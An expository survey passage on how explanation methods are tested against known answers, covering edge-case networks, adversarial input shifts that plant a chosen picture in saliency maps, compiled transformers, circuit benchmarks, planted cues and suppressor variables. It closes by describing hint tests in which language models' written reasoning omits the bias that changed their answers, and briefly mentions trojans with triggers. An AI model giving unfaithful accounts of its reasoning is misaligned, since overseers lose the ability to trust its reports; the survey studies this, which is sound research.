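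The tester also needs to choose a score and know what score guessing would get. Suppose a model has ten inputs, and the correct attribution is 1 for one of them and 0 for the rest. A random ranking puts the right input first 10% of the time. If the score is the mean squared error, random numbers between 0 and 1 get about 0.33 on average, while an explainer that always returns ten zeros gets 0.1. An explainer can therefore do much better than random numbers without using any information about the model.

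Finally, we need a reason to expect the same result on the networks that people train. The usual argument is that built networks are easier to explain, so an explainer that fails on them will also fail on real ones. This is reasonable only if the cause of the failure is also present in real networks.

### Edge cases

In an edge case, the model or input is so simple or extreme that it determines the correct explanation. The simplest example is a constant model, which gives the same output for every input. No input feature affects the output, so every attribution score should be zero. The gradient passes this test, but an edge-detection filter fails because it ignores the model.

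A disconnected input, such as $b$ in $f(a, b) = 3a$, should also get a score of zero. Some explainers fail this test by design, including SHAPR, a version of SHAP for inputs that depend on one another. If $b$ is always a copy of $a$, it predicts the output as well as $a$ does, so SHAPR gives each half the credit. This may suit someone who wants to know which inputs carry information, but it is wrong as a description of the model. The same disagreement arose over Haufe and colleagues' example of age and blood pressure.

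Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built a less obvious version. Their network adds some inputs equally to the score of every class, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, scores of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73$$

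and so do scores of 7 and 6. An explanation of the probabilities should therefore give these inputs no credit. Six of the seven explainers that Lee and colleagues tried had no measurable error. The seventh, DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, had an average error of 62.9. The method itself was not to blame. Captum, a popular software library, applied one of DeepLIFT's steps to the wrong output, and the error fell to zero once the researchers corrected this. On an ordinary network, people could easily have mistaken the wrong scores for facts about the network.

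The third edge case has two interchangeable inputs. If swapping them never changes the output and they have the same value, they should get the same score. For example, a network can compute the larger of $a$ and $b$ as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. Standard software sets the gradient of a ReLU at zero to 0, so when both inputs equal 1, the gradient is $(0, 1)$ and $b$ gets all the credit. Integrated Gradients with a reference point of $(0, 0)$ also gives $(0, 1)$, because $a$ and $b$ are equal along the whole path. A network that computes $a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$ has the same outputs, but both methods give $(1, 0)$. Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, give each input 0.5. Exact ties are rare in measurements but common among yes-or-no features.

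An explainer that always returned zeros would pass all three of these tests, so testers also need cases where the correct answer isn't zero. In Lee and colleagues' easiest case, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, such as $2a + b$, and all seven explainers were almost exactly right.

DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did worse when one input cancelled another. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10c)$, where $c$ is 0 or 1, outputs 0 when $x = 3$ and $c = 1$, but would output 3 if $c$ were 0, so both inputs matter. Yet the gradient is zero for both, and so is Integrated Gradients with a reference point of zero, because the ReLU outputs zero along the whole path. The Shapley values, measured from the same reference point, are 1.5 for $x$ and −1.5 for $c$. On Lee and colleagues' network for this case, all three methods had an error of 0.175, compared with 0.055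 for an explainer that estimates Shapley values by sampling.

### Shifting the inputs

The same temperature in degrees Celsius and in kelvins differs only by a constant, so the choice of unit should not affect which of a patient's measurements explains a diagnosis. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) based a test on this idea in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*.

Start again with $f(a, b) = 2a + b$ at $(1, 3)$. Now add 2 to every value of $a$, and lower the model's bias, its fixed offset, by 4 to compensate:

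$$f'(a', b) = 2a' + b - 4, \qquad a' = a + 2$$

The input becomes $(3, 3)$, the output is still $6 + 3 - 4 = 5$, and the weights and gradient are unchanged. But gradient times input goes from $(2, 3)$ to $(6, 3)$, so $a$ replaces $b$ as the more important input. The same adjustment works for any network. If the shift is $m$ and a unit in the first layer has weights $w$ and bias $\beta$, the new bias is $\beta - w^\top m$.

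Kindermans and colleagues took a network that classified 98.3% of MNIST digits correctly and shifted its input values from 0 to −1 for black pixels and from 1 to 0 for white pixels. The plain gradient and Guided Backprop gave identical maps before and after the shift. Gradient times input gave different maps, because the digit's white strokes now had the value 0. Applying SmoothGrad to a method did not change whether its maps matched.

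The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the reference point. It changed when the reference point was a vector of zeros, but not when it was a black image. The algebra explains why. Integrated Gradients uses the difference between the input and the reference point, and if both shift by $m$, then

$$(x + m) - (x' + m) = x - x'$$

In the small example, a reference point of $(0, 0)$ gives an attribution of $(2, 3)$. After the shift, the same reference case is $(2, 0)$, and the attribution is again $(2 \times 1, 3) = (2, 3)$. If the reference point stays at $(0, 0)$, the attribution is $(6, 3)$. This is also correct, but it compares the input with a different case, one in which the original $a$ was −2.

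Kindermans and colleagues then found shifts that also defeated the black reference image. They added a checkerboard to every image, and the checkerboard appeared in the explanations. They could even choose what would appear. To make gradient times input equal a chosen picture $\hat{s}$ for one input $x$, the shift has to be

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f / \partial x} - x$$

For $2a + b$ at $(1, 3)$, getting the attribution $(10, 0)$ requires a shift of $(10/2 - 1,\ 0/1 - 3) = (4, -3)$. The input becomes $(5, 0)$, and a bias of −5 keeps the output at 5. The researchers used a hand-drawn cat as the target attribution and limited the shift so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the explanation of a digit with both Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

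The earlier reply still holds for Integrated Gradients, because the added picture cancels if the black reference image receives the same checkerboard or cat as the digit. But readers who see only the final map cannot tell which reference point produced it. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, but they do not consider this a general solution.

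They regard invariance to such shifts as a prerequisite for a reliable explanation. This seems right for temperature, where the zero point is a convention. It is less clear for the number of bedrooms in a house, where an attribution measured from zero compares the house with one that has no bedrooms. Adding 2 to every record changes that comparison, because zero no longer represents a house with no bedrooms. A different attribution is then acceptable, as long as readers know what the comparison is.

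An explainer that passes the shift test can still depend on other arbitrary choices, such as the unit of measurement. Suppose someone records $a$ in a unit ten times smaller, so its value goes from 1 to 10 and its weight from 2 to 0.2. The gradient, which passes the shift test, changes from $(2, 1)$ to $(0.2, 1)$, reversing its ranking of the two inputs. Gradient times input, which fails the shift test, stays at $(2, 3)$.

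### Additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer use larger models that still have a known answer. The output is a sum of separate parts, each of which uses one or more inputs:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}) = \sum_j C_j$$

Here $D_j$ is the set of inputs that part $j$ uses, and $C_j$ is what the part contributes to the output. One example is the model $x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + x_4 / x_1$, which does not use its other two inputs.

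A part of a model that uses two inputs has no single correct division of credit between them. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group inputs that share a part and compare only the group's total with the correct answer. For the model $a + bc$ at $(1, 2, 3)$, the score for $a$ should be 1 and the scores for $b$ and $c$ should add up to 6, so $(1, 3, 3)$ and $(1, 6, 0)$ both pass. They also convert each explainer's scores to a common scale, which for SHAP means adding back the averages it subtracts.

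They ran five explainers on 2,000 randomly generated models. All five made larger errors when the models had more inputs and more of those inputs interacted. LIME appeared to improve with more inputs only because it returned no explanation for many of the harder models. They then trained neural networks with the same additive structure on real data. The table gives the average cosine distance between each explainer's scores and the correct ones. A distance of 0 means the scores have the right proportions, and random scores with random signs would average about 1. PDP averages the output over the data while holding one input fixed, and MAPLE, like LIME, fits a linear model around one example.

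| Data | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Reoffending | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| Credit risk | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's success almost follows from its definition. SHAP is complete and linear, so its score for an input to an additive model is the input's contribution minus the average contribution. Adding back the average gives exactly the answer key. The same is true of the totals for groups of inputs, so SHAP can only go wrong when it estimates its values from samples. The test shows that the software implements SHAP's definition well on these models, but not that the definition answers a user's question. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to doubt that it does when the question is about changing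 an input.

The other explainers' large errors are more informative. SHAPR's errors may come partly from sharing credit among related features, but LIME and MAPLE are supposed to approximate the model near each input, and they often got the contributions badly wrong. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that ordinary networks contain more interactions than these models do, so we should not expect an explainer that struggles here to do well on ordinary networks.

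### Transformers compiled from programs

Attributions describe how inputs affect an output. To test explanations of what happens inside a network, researchers need networks whose internal steps they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. Each position has a vector that every layer reads from and adds its results to.

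One program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first marks each "x" with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr assigns the marking to the first MLP layer and the averaging to the second attention layer. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing and are there only because the design requires attention and MLP layers to alternate. Of the 14 numbers in the shared vector, 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction.

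An explanation that gives the first attention layer a role in this calculation is therefore wrong. A probe could also mislead a researcher about where the network does the marking. It could predict the marks perfectly before the first MLP layer calculates them, because the input already identifies each symbol.

Compiled networks are unusual, however, because most of their weights and activations are zero and each variable has its own part of the shared vector. An explainer could therefore do well by reading single neurons. To make the networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression of the shared vector into fewer dimensions. The program that counts "x" worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

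After compression, a network built from a program that sorts numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but the program no longer described exactly how. The outputs of the compressed network's layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original network has a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity.

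Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that some explainers might rely on properties that real networks have and compiled ones lack. Such an explainer could fail this test and still work on real networks.

### Trained networks with known circuits

Another approach is to train a network in the ordinary way while forcing it to follow a known algorithm. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents 86 small transformers made this way. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs, and the last follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for the task of naming the receiver, which Sutter and colleagues also used.

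The training uses the same swaps as tests of causal abstraction, and rewards the network if its output changes as the algorithm's would. This alone doesn't stop parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. Suppose the algorithm computes $3x + 2$, and the network adds three parts, which compute $3x + 2$, $x$ and $-x$. Only the first is supposed to matter. Swaps in the first part give the right result because the other two cancel. But if $x$ is 1 and the second part is given its value for $x = 4$, the output is $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$ instead of 5. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever a swap outside the intended circuit changes the output. They trained the networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation input.

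Even this answer key depends on the kind of intervention. Suppose a part outside the circuit adds 5 to every output. Swapping its activation between inputs has no effect, because the activation is always the same, but replacing it with zero lowers the output by 5. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that replacing activations outside the circuits with their averages had no effect, but replacing some of them with zeros did. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, though many researchers already consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

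They tested five methods for finding circuits on their 16 main networks. Each method ranks the connections between parts of a network. Its score, the AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a true connection above a false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. ACDC, which intervenes on connections and checks the effect on the output, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, did poorly. EAP-IG, which takes gradients at several points as Integrated Gradients does, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

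But Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they performed perfectly. This could explain why Subnetwork Probing and EAP, which both rely on gradients, did badly. If so, part of the ranking reflects how the researchers made the networks and might not hold for networks made differently.

Circuit-finding methods have since come close to the right answer on these small networks. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares a new method, CircuitLasso, with EAP and EAP-IG on 16 of the networks. CircuitLasso and EAP-IG made the same number of errors on 11 of them and differed by at most one on average on the other five. Most errors were missed connections. CircuitLasso missed 1.90 true connections per network (about 81% of its errors), and EAP-IG missed 1.65 (about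 75%). This is a problem for anyone using these methods to check that a network has no unwanted pathway, because a short list of connections may be correct but omit part of that pathway.

Researchers can also use such networks to check fidelity scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares equal-sized circuits that the same method found for the same task, and measures how often the circuit with the better fidelity score behaves worse on new inputs. On InterpBench, this happened in 2.5% of comparisons for EAP-IG and 16.2% for a version of Subnetwork Probing. For ACDC, the rate was 8.4% when the fidelity score used activations from other inputs, but 51.9%, about the same as chance, when it used zeros.

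Many studies still take the correct answer from earlier research on real models. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, scores methods by whether they recover published circuits in GPT-2. Its new method did best on a task that involves naming the receiver, but worse than ACDC on one that involves finding a larger number. These scores measure agreement with other researchers, so when a method disagrees with a published circuit, the circuit may be wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary.

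### Which parts of MIB have a known answer

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, combines a purpose-built network with real language models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare circuit-finding methods on several tasks, but they have a known circuit for only one network, which they trained with InterpBench's approach to name the receiver. For real models they use a fidelity score. They keep a fraction $k$ of the connections, replace the rest with activations from an altered input, and measure the share $f(\mathcal{C}_k)$ of the full model's performance that remains. The score is

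$$\int_0^1 \left|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\right| dk$$

so 0 is perfect. The table shows some of the results for the task of naming the receiver. Exact patching intervenes on each connection separately instead of estimating its effect from gradients. Information flow routes look for connections where one part's output resembles the next part's input, without any intervention.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 fidelity (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 fidelity (lower is better) | Llama-3.1 fidelity (lower is better) |
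|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The methods rank differently on the known circuit than they do on fidelity. Information flow routes tie with one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit, but their fidelity scores on Qwen and Llama are about as bad as those of random circuits. Exact patching does worse than guessing on the known circuit, yet it has the best fidelity score on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because the effect of removing one connection may not predict the effect of removing several.

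One small network is not enough to show which column is the better guide. The random circuits averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so luck clearly affects the scores, and the difference between 0.71 and 0.81 may not mean much. Testing several purpose-built networks for each task would make the comparison far more useful.

The other half of MIB tests methods for locating a variable inside a model, such as the carried digit in an addition. This half has no known answer, so the researchers propose that the model adds as people do at school and test this with swaps. For $17 + 25$, the units add up to 12, so the carried digit is 1. Replacing it with the carried digit from $30 + 47$, which is 0, should make the model answer 32. The best match for this variable was 65% on Llama and 44% on Gemma. A low score might mean that the method failed to find the carried digit or, equally, that the model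 adds in some other way.

### Whether built networks resemble trained ones

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, and some explainers are sensitive to the difference. Lee and colleagues wrote the weights of their test networks by hand and also trained ordinary networks on the same data. The table gives the explainers' errors on two of the tasks, one in which the output is true if any input is true and another in which some inputs cancel others.

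| Explainer | Any input true, handwritten | Any input true, trained | Cancelling inputs, handwritten | Cancelling inputs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.287 | 0.066 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.068 |

On the first task, the error of gradient times input was about 50 times as large on the handwritten network as on the trained one, although both networks gave almost the same outputs on the test data. On the second task, Integrated Gradients was much worse than the Shapley method on the handwritten network and slightly better on the trained one. The Shapley method uses only the model's outputs, so the wiring cannot affect it directly.

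Lee and colleagues speculate that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that some of them still pass on a gradient. The trained networks also learned the second task imperfectly, so the answer key is only approximately right for them.

InterpBench's networks are closer to ordinary ones than Tracr's are. For one program, Gupta and colleagues show that the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network. They also removed the parts that ACDC had rejected and recorded the loss of accuracy. On 11 tasks, the results for ordinary networks were closer to those for InterpBench's networks than to those for Tracr's. But the ordinary networks in this comparison were also small, and each had learned a single task, whereas a language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same neurons. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because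 InterpBench's networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

They argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in networks this simple will not give faithful results on the best language models. But the small gradients they observed may be a side effect of their training method, which weakens the argument. A failure is much more informative when researchers can trace its cause. For example, Captum's error with DeepLIFT would distort explanations of any classifier that uses the same step. Integrated Gradients will miss a cancellation in any network where a single ReLU hides it, so researchers can look for such units in a real network before trusting the scores.

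## Planted cues: tests in which the model is made to rely on a known feature

Purpose-built networks have a known answer, but they may differ from ordinary networks in ways that affect an explainer. Researchers can also train an ordinary network in the ordinary way and alter only the data. They add a cue that predicts the label, such as a watermark on every photograph of one class, and later check whether the explainer highlights it. (If the cue sets off a hidden behaviour that someone planted in the model, researchers call the cue a trigger and the behaviour a trojan.)

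### Checking that the model uses the cue

A network may ignore a planted cue even when the cue predicts the label. Suppose a tester puts a watermark on every photograph of a dog and on no photograph of a bird. The network may learn to use the watermark, the dog, or both. If it learned to recognise dogs, a tester who assumes it relies on the watermark will wrongly reject an explainer that highlights the dog. The tester therefore needs to measure the network's accuracy on photographs without the watermark and on photographs with everything except the watermark hidden.

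| What the network relies on | Accuracy without the watermark | Accuracy with only the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The watermark | Falls to chance | Stays high |
| The animal | Stays high | Falls to chance |
| Either one is enough | Stays high | Stays high |

Without these checks, the tester doesn't know which of the first two networks was trained, and those two need opposite explanations, so the test can't show whether an explanation is correct. Checking only one column isn't enough. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2020), in which the background of each photograph always matched the animal, a dog or a bird. The network was accurate on backgrounds alone, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only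 the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the same data could also be accurate on the animals alone, which puts it in the third row of the table.

Removing a cue often lowers accuracy only part of the way to chance. The tester then knows that the cue matters, but not how much importance an explanation should assign to it.

### BAM: comparing pairs of models

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, avoid this problem by testing only whether a feature gets more credit in one case than in another. They built their benchmark, BAM, by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. It has 1,000 images for each combination, or 100,000 in total. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

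Removing the objects left the object network doing no better than guessing but did not reduce the scene network's accuracy. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. A dog therefore matters more to the object network than to the scene network, and an explainer should give it a higher score for the object network.

They also trained ten networks to classify scenes, varying how informative a dog was. For the first network, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. For the second, dogs appeared in two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog from the bamboo forests lowered accuracy on them from 97% to 78% in the first network, which still recognised most of them, and from 95% to 93% in the last. The drop was 14 to 21 points when dogs appeared in up to six kinds of scene, and it almost disappeared at seven. The check therefore supports dividing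 the networks into two groups better than it supports ranking all ten.

BAM has three scores:

- The model contrast score is the average attribution to the object's pixels in the object network minus the average in the scene network. If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.4. An explainer that always returns zeros gets 0.
- The input dependence rate uses only the scene network, for which a pasted object is less useful than the scenery it covers. The score is the share of images in which that region gets less credit with the object than without it. Random regions score about 50%.
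- The input independence rate uses a dog whose pixels Yang and Kim adjusted until adding it hardly changed the network's output. The score is the share of images in which adding this dog changes the region's average attribution by less than 10%, a threshold they chose by eye.

TCAV, which uses example images to measure the importance of a whole concept, such as "dog", did best on the first score, with Grad-CAM close behind. Guided Backprop drew the dog's outline for all the scene networks, regardless of how informative the dog was. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the other two scores, which do not apply to TCAV. When the adjusted dog appeared, most of the other explainers gave much more credit to the region in over 80% of images, although the dog had almost no effect on the output.

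The third score should be read alongside the other two, because an explainer that gives every pixel the same value would get 100%. One that returns random noise would get nearly 100%, since the average of thousands of random numbers hardly varies. The plain gradient had a low model contrast score, and its good result on the third score may come partly from its maps' resemblance to noise. That resemblance cannot explain its good input dependence rate, because noise would score about 50% on that measure.

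### Making the cue indispensable

Zhou and colleagues found a way to force a network to use the cue. They first weaken the link between the photographs and their labels. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. At $r = 0.5$, the labels are coin tosses, and nothing in the original photograph helps to predict them. They then add the cue according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most

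$$p^* = \max(r,\ 1-r)$$

so a network that does much better must be using it. With $r = 0.5$, the chance that a classifier would get 190 or more of 200 test photographs right by luck is about $10^{-44}$. This check doesn't require the tester to remove anything, so it avoids the risk that a network fails on altered images only because they look unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection to the removal checks in BAM.

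They used photographs of birds from pairs of species that are easy to confuse, and five kinds of cue: a watermark, a darkened centre, blurred edges, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe with random pixels. They trained 100 networks, each with one pair of species and one cue, and kept the 70% of them that were more than 95% accurate. The score for an attribution $s$ is the share of the total that falls in the region $F$ where the cue can appear:

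$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

For these networks, Zhou and colleagues expect a correct explanation to score close to 100%, whatever the size of the region. A random map scores the region's share of the image, or 40% if the region covers 40%. When the cue is large, a map that looks impressive may therefore be only slightly better than a random one.

None of the five explainers (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the regions covered an average of 40% of the image. That is about halfway between a random map and a perfect one, since $(0.69 - 0.40)/(1 - 0.40) \approx 0.48$.

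The region has to include places where the cue could appear but doesn't. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have a watermark at the bottom. A network can classify an image as negative because the top is bare, and an explainer that highlights the bare top is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where any version of the cue could appear. Even so, the explainers were often better at highlighting a watermark than at highlighting the place where one was missing.

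The experiments also varied how visible the cue was. SHAP assigned more importance to larger watermarks than to smaller ones, although the networks relied on both. The other combinations showed no consistent trend. SHAP's weakness with small watermarks matters more than its strength with large ones, because engineers most need help finding cues that are hard to see.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the bird itself is informative too, and the correct division of credit depends on the definition. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values of accuracy. Suppose $r = 0.7$ and the network is always right. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.7 with only the bird, and 1 with the cue, with or without the bird. If the bird alone gives the full 0.7, the credit is

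$$\text{cue} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.7)\big] = 0.4, \qquad \text{bird} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.7 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.1$$

so the cue should get at least 80% of the total. SHAP's score for the watermark fell as $r$ rose, as it should, but its scores for the other cues did not show this trend, even though SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values.

The same method works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Networks learned to tell the two apart with more than 97% accuracy. These networks use attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to an average, and which people often read as an explanation. The articles were the only words that mattered, but over 11 training runs they received an average of 10.3% of the attention,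 little more than their 7.9% share of the words. The network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the vector for "beer" may depend on whether "a" or "the" came before it. Heavy attention to "beer" may then be part of how the network works, but it is a poor guide to which words in the review matter.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explainer before relying on it, by training a model on similar data with a planted cue and checking that the explainer finds the cue. If it doesn't, that is a good reason to distrust it for similar cues. Finding a watermark is weaker evidence in its favor, because the results varied so much from cue to cue.

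### When the answer key penalises a true explanation

Zhou and colleagues say that pixels outside the chosen region cannot contribute to a network's high accuracy. This is plausible for a watermark but doubtful for a darkened centre, because a network can judge whether the centre of a photograph is unusually dark by comparing it with the edges. On their own, the edges contain no information about the label, but they help the network interpret the centre. They would then be suppressor variables, like the patient's age in the blood pressure example, and an explainer that correctly attributed importance to them would get a lower score.

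Numbers make the problem exact in the earlier example, where a model subtracts pure noise from a noisy input. The answer is $y = z$, which is 1 or −1. The noise $d$ is −2, 0 or 2 and is independent of $z$. The inputs are $u = z + d$ and $v = d$, and the model computes $u - v$.

| $z$ | $d$ | $u$ | $v$ | Model's output, $u - v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
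| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The model is always right. Someone who knows only $v$ can only guess, because each value of $v$ occurs equally often with both answers. Someone who knows only $u$ can be right at most two thirds of the time, because $u = 1$ and $u = -1$ each occur with both answers. If a tester replaces $v$ with its average, 0, the output becomes $u$, which has the wrong sign in two of the six rows. The removal check would therefore confirm that the model relies on $v$.

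The gradient is $(1, -1)$, which describes the model exactly. A benchmark that marks $u$ as relevant and $v$ as irrelevant would give this explanation a score of 50%, the same as a random map with two inputs. It would give the full score to $(1, 0)$, which describes a different and worse model.

Haufe and colleagues defend the benchmark. They require an explainer to credit a feature only if it is statistically associated with the target, which they call the statistical association property. They argue that people assume this association whenever they use an explanation to check a model, make a discovery or choose what to change. For example, a hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex only to remove an effect of sex from another input. A regulator who sees "sex" highlighted could conclude that the model discriminates, even though the weight makes its output independent of sex.

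They also question whether a model like $u - v$ uses $v$ at all, because in the process that produced the data, a change in $d$ changes $u$ and $v$ together and the output stays the same. This reasoning works for patients, since an older patient has both a higher age and a higher normal blood pressure, and the two cancel. But if a nurse types in the wrong age, only one input changes, and the output is wrong. An engineer who wants to know which typing errors are dangerous needs an explanation that includes age.

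Explainers that pass this test use the statistics of the training data. Wilming and colleagues show that a method called Pattern, which takes the covariance of each input with the model's output, gives the suppressor a score of exactly zero. In the example, the covariances are 1 for $u$ and 0 for $v$, even though the model uses $v$. For a model that outputs $u$ and ignores $v$, they are about 3.67 and 2.67, because $u$ and $v$ share the same noise. Pattern therefore describes the model poorly, though it may be useful for studying data. Haufe and colleagues say that Pattern and its successors have the statistical association property only under certain conditions.

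The property is also a problem when inputs are informative only in combination. If $y$ is the XOR of two independent coin tosses, neither toss alone is associated with $y$. Taken literally, the property rules out crediting either toss, even though the two together determine $y$. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that more complex cases still need clear definitions.

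Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) took a different position from Haufe and colleagues in an earlier paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argue that an explanation should be true to the model in most uses, but true to the data when people care more about the world than about a particular model. They compare two versions of Shapley values. The interventional version changes some inputs independently of the others, while the observational version, like SHAPR, accounts for how inputs usually occur together.

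One experiment used a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. Each applicant's features were ranked with the interventional and observational versions of the explanation method, and the top features were set, one at a time, to their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much more, because the observational version gives some credit to features that the model doesn't use. Another experiment used a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and a model fitted to use few genes. The observational version found more of the 40, because it also gave credit to genes closely correlated with the ones in the model.

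Neither version satisfies Haufe and colleagues, because both give credit to $v$. In the last row of the table above, where $u = 1$ and $v = 2$, the interventional values are 1 for $u$ and −2 for $v$, and the observational values are −0.5 for each. Each pair adds up to the output of −1. Changing inputs independently can also test the model on cases that never occur, as Aas, Jullum and Løland argue in work that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises. For example, $u = 3$ with $v = -2$ gives an output of 5, although the answer is always 1 or −1.

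Chen and colleagues' view is better for testing explanations of a model. Haufe and colleagues concede part of this. They say that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose.

Many benchmarks nevertheless follow the stricter rule. *EXACT* (2024), a platform for comparing explainers, focuses on credit given to suppressors, which it counts as false positives. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) likewise treats such credit as an error to reduce. A recent example with images is *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), which studies a transformation that removes correlations between pixels. In one of its artificial datasets, a pattern dims the background instead of covering it:

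$$x = \big(1 - \alpha\, (R \circ a)\big)\,(G \circ \eta)$$

Here $a$ is the pattern that determines the class, $R$ places it in the image, $\alpha$ sets its strength, and $G \circ \eta$ is the background noise. Suppose the background has a brightness of 0.8 at two neighbouring pixels, and the pattern halves the brightness of one of them to 0.4. That pixel alone doesn't show whether the pattern is there or the background is dark. If neighbouring pixels usually have similar backgrounds, the other pixel's brightness of 0.8 indicates that the first has been dimmed. Both pixels therefore help the network detect the pattern, but the answer key contains only the pattern, so it leaves out the second pixel.

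The two sides should agree when the background noise is uncorrelated, because one pixel then gives no information about the noise in another. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), an earlier image benchmark, includes uncorrelated noise, correlated noise and real photographs as backgrounds. If a network uses only the pattern, an explainer that highlights uncorrelated noise is wrong on either view.

### Hints in a language model's prompt

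Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This text looks like an explanation of the answer, and testers can check it with planted cues. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and then asks again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions the professor.

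Keeping only the cases in which the answer switches checks that the model relied on the hint, just as removing a watermark and measuring the fall in accuracy checks that it relied on the watermark. If the model ignores the hint, its reasoning doesn't need to mention it. Some switches are coincidences, since any change to a prompt can change an uncertain answer. If an irrelevant sentence would move 2% of answers to the hinted answer, and the hint moves 20%, about a tenth of the selected cases are not due to the hint, and a faithful explanation of those would not mention it.

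Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biases to prompts, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention the bias. Those models are now outdated, and developers have since trained reasoning models, which produce much longer chains of thought.

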